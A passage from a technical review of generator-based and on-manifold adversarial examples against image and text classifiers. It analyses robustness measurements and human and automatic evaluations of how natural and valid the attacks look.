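| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

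The theoretical limit on the latent step is 1.6% for both datasets, and the measured steps are between about a sixth and two-fifths of that. The theory is much less informative about pixels, where the limits are 36% for SVHN and 10% for CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues think the pixel limits are loose because they estimated the generator's smoothness conservatively.

These results count against using latent distance as a substitute for accuracy. On SVHN, LeNet makes more than twice as many errors as ResNet-18, but their latent steps are the same. On CIFAR-10, the network with by far the most errors has the longest latent step. That network was trained on PGD images, and Zhao and colleagues do not mention any adversarially trained networks among their 80. The correlation they found may hold only for classifiers that differ in size, data and regularisation. But the two experiments are not directly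 comparable, because Fawzi and colleagues measured the lower quarter of distances on generated images, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over test images.

Latent distance is also a poor measure of norm-bounded robustness. Adversarial training made the Wide ResNet ten times as robust to arbitrary pixel changes, but only 1.2 times as robust when measured by latent distance (Δz).

In principle, modifying a classifier can bring the two kinds of robustness closer together. Fawzi and colleagues modify a classifier so that, for any input, it finds the nearest generated image and returns the original classifier's label for that image. Suppose a pixel change of length r turns a generated image x into x′ and changes the modified classifier's label. Since x is a generated image at distance r from x′, the generated image nearest to x′ is at most r from x′ and therefore at most 2r from x. The modified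 classifier's robustness to arbitrary changes is therefore at least half its robustness to changes that stay among generated images. ResNet-101 on SVHN comes close to this without modification, as its robustness to changes among generated images is 2.2 times its robustness to arbitrary changes. For the ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it is about 30 times. The modification depends on a good generator, because a real photograph gets the label of its nearest generated image, even when the two look quite different.

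### Errors on and off the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested both kinds of robustness on data whose manifold they knew exactly. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The typeface, the letter and the transformation determine every pixel, so the program that draws the letters is a perfect generator.

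They first ran a norm-bounded attack with ε = 0.3 and found that the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image was almost always the original image. The noise therefore moves the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle, not towards a differently shaped letter. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

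They then searched along the manifold by maximising

L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every entry of ζ between −0.3 and 0.3

where dec is the decoder that turns latent vectors into images. This uses gradients, unlike the random search by Zhao and colleagues. For real datasets, they trained a separate VAE-GAN, a combination of an autoencoder and a GAN, for each class. Since the decoder for one class should produce only that class, the true label should stay the same, which a single generator for all ten digits cannot ensure. In practice the decoders were imperfect and produced some malformed characters, and most of the adversarial faces were not very realistic.

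To see how each kind of robustness relates to accuracy, Stutz and colleagues trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The success rate of norm-bounded attacks hardly changed, unless the network was trained adversarially. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where the VAE-GAN's images were less like real test errors.

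This supports the correlation that Zhao and colleagues found, at least for networks of one design trained on different amounts of data. Stutz and colleagues go further, saying that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example is indeed an error on an image that could occur in the data, but test error measures how common such images are, while an attack measures how often there is one near an input. As the isoperimetric calculation shows, a classifier with an error rate near 1% can have an error fairly close to most inputs. Two classifiers with the same test error can also differ in on-manifold robustness if one's errors lie in a single region and the other's are scattered.

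### Training on on-manifold examples

If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by choosing the classifier's weights w to minimise

Σₙ max over ζ of L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ)

For each training image, the inner search finds the variation the classifier handles worst, and the classifier then learns to label it correctly. On FONTS, this improved accuracy considerably, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST, where the manifold was harder to approximate. Replacing the VAE-GAN with a search over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations restored the gain on both datasets. This search also worked better than applying the same transformations at random, so choosing the worst variation matters. The results suggest that the quality of the generator limits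 how much this kind of training can improve accuracy.

On FONTS, ordinary adversarial training on norm-bounded examples needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues explain that the network has to learn to ignore noise patterns that do not occur in real images, as well as learn the task. Combining this training with on-manifold training improved accuracy but reduced robustness to norm-bounded examples. On-manifold training can therefore make a classifier more accurate, but it does not replace a defence against pixel noise.

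Training on generated images may not be a lasting defence against them either. In experiments by Dunn and colleagues, newly trained generators still fooled the classifier after 30 rounds of this training. However, *AdvDiffuser* (2023), which makes adversarial examples with a diffusion model, reports that training on them improved robustness to kinds of attack that the classifier had not seen in training.

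*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) tries to combine both aims in one search, for datasets in which some classes have few examples. It changes the PGD update to

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + η · ∇ₓ[L(f(x + δₜ), y) − λ · d(φ(x + δₜ))])

Here δ is the pixel change, η is the step size and Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The function φ gives the features the classifier computes from the image, and d is their distance from the manifold of the correct class. A larger λ keeps the search closer to that manifold. However, the classifier learns φ during training, so an image whose features are close to the manifold may still look unrealistic. The pixel limit also rules out larger natural changes, such as moving a stroke.

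*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) applies a similar idea to attacks. According to the paper, norm-bounded attacks fail against other models because they drift off the manifold into regions where errors are specific to the model being attacked. The proposed attack pushes the image back towards the manifold while keeping the change within the norm bound. This would suggest that classifiers share more of their errors on the manifold than off it. Song and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their generated digits usually transferred less well than the versions with norm-bounded noise. But they made those digits against an adversarially trained network, whose errors may differ from those of ordinary classifiers.

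## How naturalness is judged

Whether a generated digit looks handwritten is a human judgment, so Zhao and colleagues asked people in a pilot study. For each of 20 test images, two per digit, they made one adversarial example against the random forest and another against LeNet. They collected 13 responses to each question. For entailment, they used 20 sentence pairs, generated new hypotheses against the LSTM and TreeLSTM, and collected four responses to each question.

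| Question | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *Digits* | Random forest | LeNet |
| Does it look handwritten? | 88% (± 4) | 71% (± 6) |
| Which is closer to the original? | 87% (± 4) | 13% (± 4) |
| *Sentences* | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
| Is it grammatical? | 86% (± 8) | 78% (± 9) |
| Is it similar to the original? | 81% (± 9) | 58% (± 11) |

The paper gives no margins of error. The rough 95% margins in brackets assume that 13 people judged every image and four people judged every sentence, which makes 260 answers for each image percentage and 80 for each sentence percentage. The reported percentages fit this assumption. For example, 13 answers in total could not produce 88%, because 11 out of 13 is 85% and 12 out of 13 is 92%. But answers about the same image are not independent. If everyone agreed about every image, the study would effectively contain only 20 observations,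 and the margin on LeNet's 71% would grow to 20 points.

With the smaller margins, the examples against LeNet clearly look less handwritten than those against the forest. The difference in grammar between the examples against the two text classifiers could be chance, but the difference in similarity probably is not. People's answers about closeness agree with the latent distances, which were also larger for LeNet and TreeLSTM, so latent distance seems to track how close people judge the examples to be. But similarity is a weaker property than validity, and nobody relabelled the new sentence pairs.

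The 88% and 71% also lack a baseline, because Zhao and colleagues report no ratings for real digits. MNIST contains some odd handwriting, so people might reject some real digits too. If they accepted only 90% of real digits, the examples against the forest, at 88%, would be nearly as natural as real ones, but if they accepted 99%, the examples would be noticeably less natural.

In another question, people compared the GAN's changes with those made by FGSM, both against LeNet, and found the GAN's more natural 78% of the time. On the same assumptions, the margin of error is 5 points, or 18 in the worst case, so the preference is real. But it applies only to the strength of FGSM they saw. Zhao and colleagues caution that their FGSM images may not be representative, since a different ε gives very different results. With a small enough ε, nobody would notice the noise, but LeNet might not be fooled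 either, so a fair comparison has to hold the attack's success rate constant.

### Attacks of similar strength

Song and colleagues made such a comparison on the two certified MNIST classifiers. They raised the limit on PGD until it succeeded about as often as their GAN attack. Then, in an A/B test, they showed people an adversarial digit beside a randomly chosen real one and asked which was synthetic. People who cannot tell the two apart are right 50% of the time.

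| Classifier under attack | PGD limit ε | People picked out the PGD image | People picked out the GAN image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 0.31 | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.2 | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The GAN images are harder to spot, but people still spot them far more often than chance. If viewers either recognise the synthetic image or guess, a score of 76.8% means that they recognised 54% of the images and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 46%. By the same calculation, they recognised 86% of the PGD images in the first row.

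Song and colleagues give no sample size for this test, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The success rates for the two attacks are equal, but they measure different things.

The choice of classifiers is a larger limitation. Both were built to withstand small pixel changes, so PGD had to add heavy noise to fool them. Against an ordinary classifier of photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues needed a change of only 0.007 per pixel, which is close to invisible. A GAN would probably lose an A/B test against such a small change. The result therefore supports the claim that when an attacker has to make large changes to fool a robust classifier, a generator can hide them better than noise can.

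Song and colleagues had five workers label each image as one of the ten digits or as "N/A", which was for images that were not legitimate or belonged to no class. Without the "N/A" option, workers would have to assign a digit to a meaningless scribble, and the intended digit might win the majority vote by chance. To test the procedure, the researchers also had workers label ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

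A majority vote can hide considerable disagreement among judges. All five workers agreed on roughly half of the adversarial images, with some variation between datasets. About half of these images would therefore fail in the contest that Brown and colleagues designed, where a single dissenting judge can reject an image.

### Separating the attack from the generator

People may pick out a GAN image because the attack has distorted it or because the GAN's images are imperfect even without an attack. Song and colleagues' A/B test cannot separate these causes because it did not include unattacked GAN images. Poursaeed and colleagues did include them, using the same StyleGAN generator as for their adversarial images.

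They first had three workers label each of 4,800 adversarial pictures of scenes, cars and cats. Half the pictures were made by changing the generator's style variables and half by changing its noise. The majority label matched the intended one for 98.7% of the style-based pictures and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. A few style changes produced pictures that nobody could recognise. These rates are much higher than Song and colleagues', but it is also harder to turn a bedroom into a kitchen by accident than a 1 into a 7.

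In a second experiment, workers decided whether pictures were real or generated. They called 74.7% of the unaltered StyleGAN pictures real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based adversarial ones and 70.8% of the style-based ones. If each percentage is based on 2,400 pictures, the margin of error for the difference between two percentages is about 2.5 points. The 3.9-point drop for style-based pictures is therefore probably genuine, while the 0.4-point drop for noise-based ones could be due to chance.

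Almost all the unnaturalness in these pictures thus comes from the generator. It is unclear how much there is, because the workers also judged 2,400 real photographs and Poursaeed and colleagues do not report how many of those they called real. People sometimes suspect real pictures of being fake, so the figure could be well below 100%. Without it, this experiment does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the adversarial images look "indistinguishable from natural images".

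A valid picture does not always look natural. Across the two experiments, workers gave nearly every style-based picture the right label but called about 29% of them fake.

The small drop for noise is informative because the study was large. With 2,400 pictures in each group, the data rule out a drop of more than about 3 points. With 24 pictures in each group, the margin would be about 25 points, and the same 0.4-point drop would not show whether people could see the attack. A standard significance test would find "no significant difference" in both cases.

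### Testing for equivalence

An attacker who claims that changes are imperceptible is claiming that two averages are almost the same. Most statistical tests are designed to show that two averages differ, and a small or careless study often misses a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore built their framework, SCOOTER, around an equivalence test, which requires the researcher to show that any difference is smaller than a stated limit.

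People rate each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Let d be the average rating of real pictures minus the average rating of adversarial ones. The null hypothesis is that the two kinds of picture are not equivalent, meaning that d is below −0.2 or above 0.2. An attack passes only if both possibilities can be rejected, each at the 5% level. This requires the 90% confidence interval for d to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

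Suppose a small study finds d = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. The difference is not significant on a standard test, since 0.5 is only 1.25 standard errors from zero. The attack rightly does not pass the equivalence test, because the true difference could easily be 1. Now suppose a large study finds d = 0.08 with a standard error of 0.03. This difference is significant on a standard test, but the 90% interval, from 0.03 to 0.13, is within the limit, so the attack passes the equivalence test. People can tell the pictures apart on average, but only very slightly.

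Fazlija and colleagues based the limit of 0.2 on data from their first three experiments. They drew 50 million groups of 50 raters from each experiment and recorded how the average rating of real pictures varied. In the experiment with the widest spread, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. The choice of raters alone can therefore shift the average by up to about 0.2. This doesn't show that a difference starts to matter to viewers at 0.2, and another researcher could defend a different limit.

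Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial ones, chosen at random, along with six attention checks. The study covered six attacks, and 346 people completed it. The photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers removed those with watermarks, borders or visible filters. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, so they had to do more than add faint noise.

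| Attack | What it mainly changes | Fools the classifier | Rating, adversarial | Rating, real | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | edges and backgrounds | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | the whole picture | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | overall hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | textures and background edges | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
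| cAdv | patches of colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | colours of whole regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change colours, and the other three use diffusion models. All six failed the test. AdvPP came closest, but its difference was still more than five times the limit. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack with 50 more people, and it also failed, with a difference of 1.01. That attack had fooled the classifier on only 108 of 2,966 photographs.

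The ratings of the real photographs drop from around 1 to 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment and 0.72 in the ACA experiment. When the altered pictures are less obvious, people become less sure about the real ones. They also take longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 for the other attacks. An adversarial picture's rating depends partly on the pictures around it, so researchers should compare it with the ratings of real pictures from the same session.

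Fazlija and colleagues' table suggests a fairly strong inverse relationship between an attack's success rate and the average rating of its adversarial pictures, although they write that success rate does not correlate with imperceptibility. The rank correlation is −0.83, but six attacks are too few to be confident about it. Such a relationship would make sense, because people rated only the pictures that had fooled the classifier. AdvPP succeeded on 8% of the photographs, presumably the ones where a slight change was enough, while Natural Color Fool succeeded on almost all of them, including the hard ones. A stricter comparison would match the attacks' success rates, as Song and colleagues tried to do, or use only photographs on which every attack succeeds.

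The study is a demanding test for two reasons. First, participants knew they were looking for modifications, and to take part they had to find the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Someone scrolling past a photograph with no reason for suspicion would notice less. Second, the robust target forces larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. Fazlija and colleagues chose it on the grounds that someone worried about attacks would use such a model.

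None of the attacks used a GAN, so the results do not directly measure the naturalness of Zhao and colleagues' images. The most similar attack is ACA, which also maps a photograph into a generative model's latent space, searches there and generates a new picture. Fazlija and colleagues report that ACA's pictures only vaguely resemble the originals, with abstract-looking main objects and less detailed backgrounds. ACA uses a diffusion model from 2023, and a GAN from 2017 would be unlikely to do better on the same ImageNet photographs. Handwritten digits are much easier to generate, but nobody has run an equivalence test on them.

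### Automatic scores

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so many researchers rely on automatic scores instead. Na and colleagues, for example, evaluated their adversarial faces only with such scores. Fazlija and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the human ratings.

The best known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. A neural network turns each image into a list of features. If m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the two collections, and S₁ and S₂ describe how the features vary together, the Fréchet distance is

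‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower value means that the collections are more alike. FID takes its features from a network called Inception, while Fazlija and colleagues used a newer one, DINOv2.

They also tried 15 scores that compare each adversarial picture with its original, including LPIPS, SSIM and TOPIQ (a learned measure of image quality). Finally, they had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, rate every picture from −2 to +2, with instructions based on those for people.

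| Attack | Rating by people | Rating by GPT-4o | Share GPT-4o called modified | Fréchet distance | Correlation of TOPIQ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% | 1,865 | 0.10 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% | 1,329 | 0.46 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% | 793 | 0.14 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% | 696 | 0.27 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% | 548 | −0.06 |
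| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% | 147 | 0.13 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the order people gave them. It gives by far the best score to Natural Color Fool, whose pictures people found the most obviously altered. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that such scores do not reflect human perception.

The number of pictures may explain much of the reversal. Natural Color Fool succeeded on more than 2,700 photographs, so its collection shows nearly the same subjects as the real one. AdvPP succeeded on only 241, which cannot cover the same range of subjects, and small samples are known to inflate the Fréchet distance. Calculating the distance for 241 unaltered photographs would show how much the alterations themselves contribute. Because the distance compares whole collections, a low value is not evidence that any single picture looks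 real.

Scores for individual pictures did only slightly better. TOPIQ scores matched people's ratings most consistently, but the correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. SSIM's correlation was just 0.07 for SemanticAdv, the attack on which most of the other scores did best. Some of these correlations are low because the average human ratings are unreliable. Participants gave about 3,050 ratings to 1,839 of the Natural Color Fool pictures, fewer than two each on average. Too few ratings cannot explain the result for AdvPP, where the correlation was only 0.10 even though each picture got about ten ratings.

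One reason to expect weak agreement is that LPIPS and SSIM measure how close a picture is to its original, whereas the people in this study judged each picture by itself. A car changed from red to blue is far from its original but may look perfectly real. Closeness guarantees naturalness only when the adversarial picture is practically identical to a real photograph. The SSIM scores above 0.99 that Khine and colleagues report are in this range, so the weak correlations are no reason to doubt those images. Na and colleagues' faces changed much more, so a good LPIPS score is weaker evidence that they look real.

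A comparison by Poursaeed and colleagues has a similar weakness. They plotted network features of real faces, their own adversarial faces and those made by Song and colleagues. Poursaeed and colleagues' adversarial faces mixed with the real ones, while Song and colleagues' formed a more separate group. But the real faces came from a high-resolution collection for which StyleGAN was trained, and Song and colleagues used a generator designed for 64 × 64 pixel images. The separation could reflect sharpness as much as any difference between the attacks.

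GPT-4o's ratings were closer to human judgment. It rated 95.8% of real photographs as real and gave negative ratings to most of the adversarial pictures from five of the six attacks. Rating all 2,966 pictures from a fully successful attack would cost about $4.90, so Fazlija and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o as a preliminary screen.

If GPT-4o calls most of an attack's pictures modified, people will probably agree, so the researcher can skip the human study. A good score proves little, because GPT-4o gave AdvPP's pictures a positive average rating and people did not. The judging model is also a kind of image classifier, so an attacker could search for pictures that fool both it and the original target. Newer models may well detect more modified pictures, but people would still need to rate any attack optimised against those models.

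### Sentences with swapped words

In the largest study of adversarial text, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine attacks that replace individual words to fool classifiers of film and service reviews, and had 378 adults judge the results. Each participant first read five adversarial and five original texts of at most 50 words, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

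Overall, people in this study gave 28.14% of the adversarial texts a different label and judged 60.3% to be computer-altered. The baseline rates, for the original texts, were 11.2% and 21.4%. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points and 39 of the 60.

| Attack | Texts with the intended label | Texts judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| *Original texts* | 88.8% | 21.4% |
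| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

There are only two labels, so people would match the intended one half the time by guessing, and they do barely better on texts from BAE and CLARE. Both methods take their replacements from a masked language model, which can suggest "dull" in place of "delightful" because either word fits in a review. People find these texts less suspicious than most others, but many have become reviews with the opposite opinion. TextFooler, which looks for synonyms, keeps the label far more often, but people notice more of its changes.

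Among these attacks, those that do better on fluency therefore do worse on validity, but this isn't true of all nine. PSO does badly on both measures, and FGA does comparatively well on both. FGA is a faster version of the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues. In this study it never changed more than 20% of the words, whereas most of the others could change up to 40%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of validity, compared with the original texts, for IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA. Concluding that there is no loss would require an equivalence test. If the 1,890 judgments of adversarial texts were split evenly among the nine attacks, FGA's measured loss of 4.6 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10 points.

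Changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on its validity. This suggests that capping the number of swapped words, as some attacks do, is not a reliable way to preserve the label.

People could often identify the changes as well. In texts that they suspected, they identified 45% of the altered words without knowing how many there were. In a separate task where they were told the number, they identified 52%. They were more suspicious when the meaning was unclear, and thought a computer had altered 87% of the adversarial texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear".

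Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people were more suspicious of adversarial texts without grammatical errors (73.0%) than of those with errors (44.6%). They conclude that grammar does not explain why a text seems unnatural.

A mix-up in the analysis is a more likely explanation. The questionnaire asked whether each text "respects grammar rules", so "yes" means that there are no errors. If someone read "yes" as "there are errors", the result would be reversed. Another part of the study supports this explanation. When people saw an adversarial text beside its original, they said that BERT-Attack had added errors most often of all the attacks and CLARE least often. But for texts shown alone, the reported error rate is highest for CLARE and lowest for BERT-Attack. Across the nine attacks, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.80, when one would expect it to be positive. Reversing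 the answers makes the correlation positive and also makes people more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, rather than less.

The study covered only English reviews and attacks that replace words. It did not include sentences generated from a latent space. The only human evidence on those comes from Zhao and colleagues' pilot, which collected four responses per question.

### What an attack can guarantee

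Anyone who has the original image can subtract it from a norm-bounded adversarial example and confirm that no pixel has changed by more than ε. This check works for every image, but it guarantees only that the two images are close. A photograph changed by at most ε = 0.007 in practice still looks natural, but a digit changed by up to ε = 0.2 may not. The label can also change, since people sometimes read a different digit even within the bound.

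A generator has no comparable check. Its training improves the average image from a random latent vector, but the attacker keeps only the images that the classifier gets wrong, which can be much worse than average. Suppose that 1% of a generator's 7s are too malformed for people to read as 7s, and that the classifier mislabels half of the malformed ones and 1% of the good ones. In 10,000 images, it mislabels 50 of the 100 malformed 7s and 99 of the 9,900 good ones, so about a third of the images that fool it are malformed.

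Those rates are invented, but the result is realistic. People gave the requested label to only 66% of the misclassified images from Dunn and colleagues' ordinary GAN. An attack that searches for errors may find malformed images even more often, or less often if it includes a term that keeps the images in their class. Neither the generator's average quality nor the length of the latent step shows which will happen. Researchers therefore have to measure both the label and the realism by asking people, and the results apply only to the particular attack, classifier and kind of image tested.
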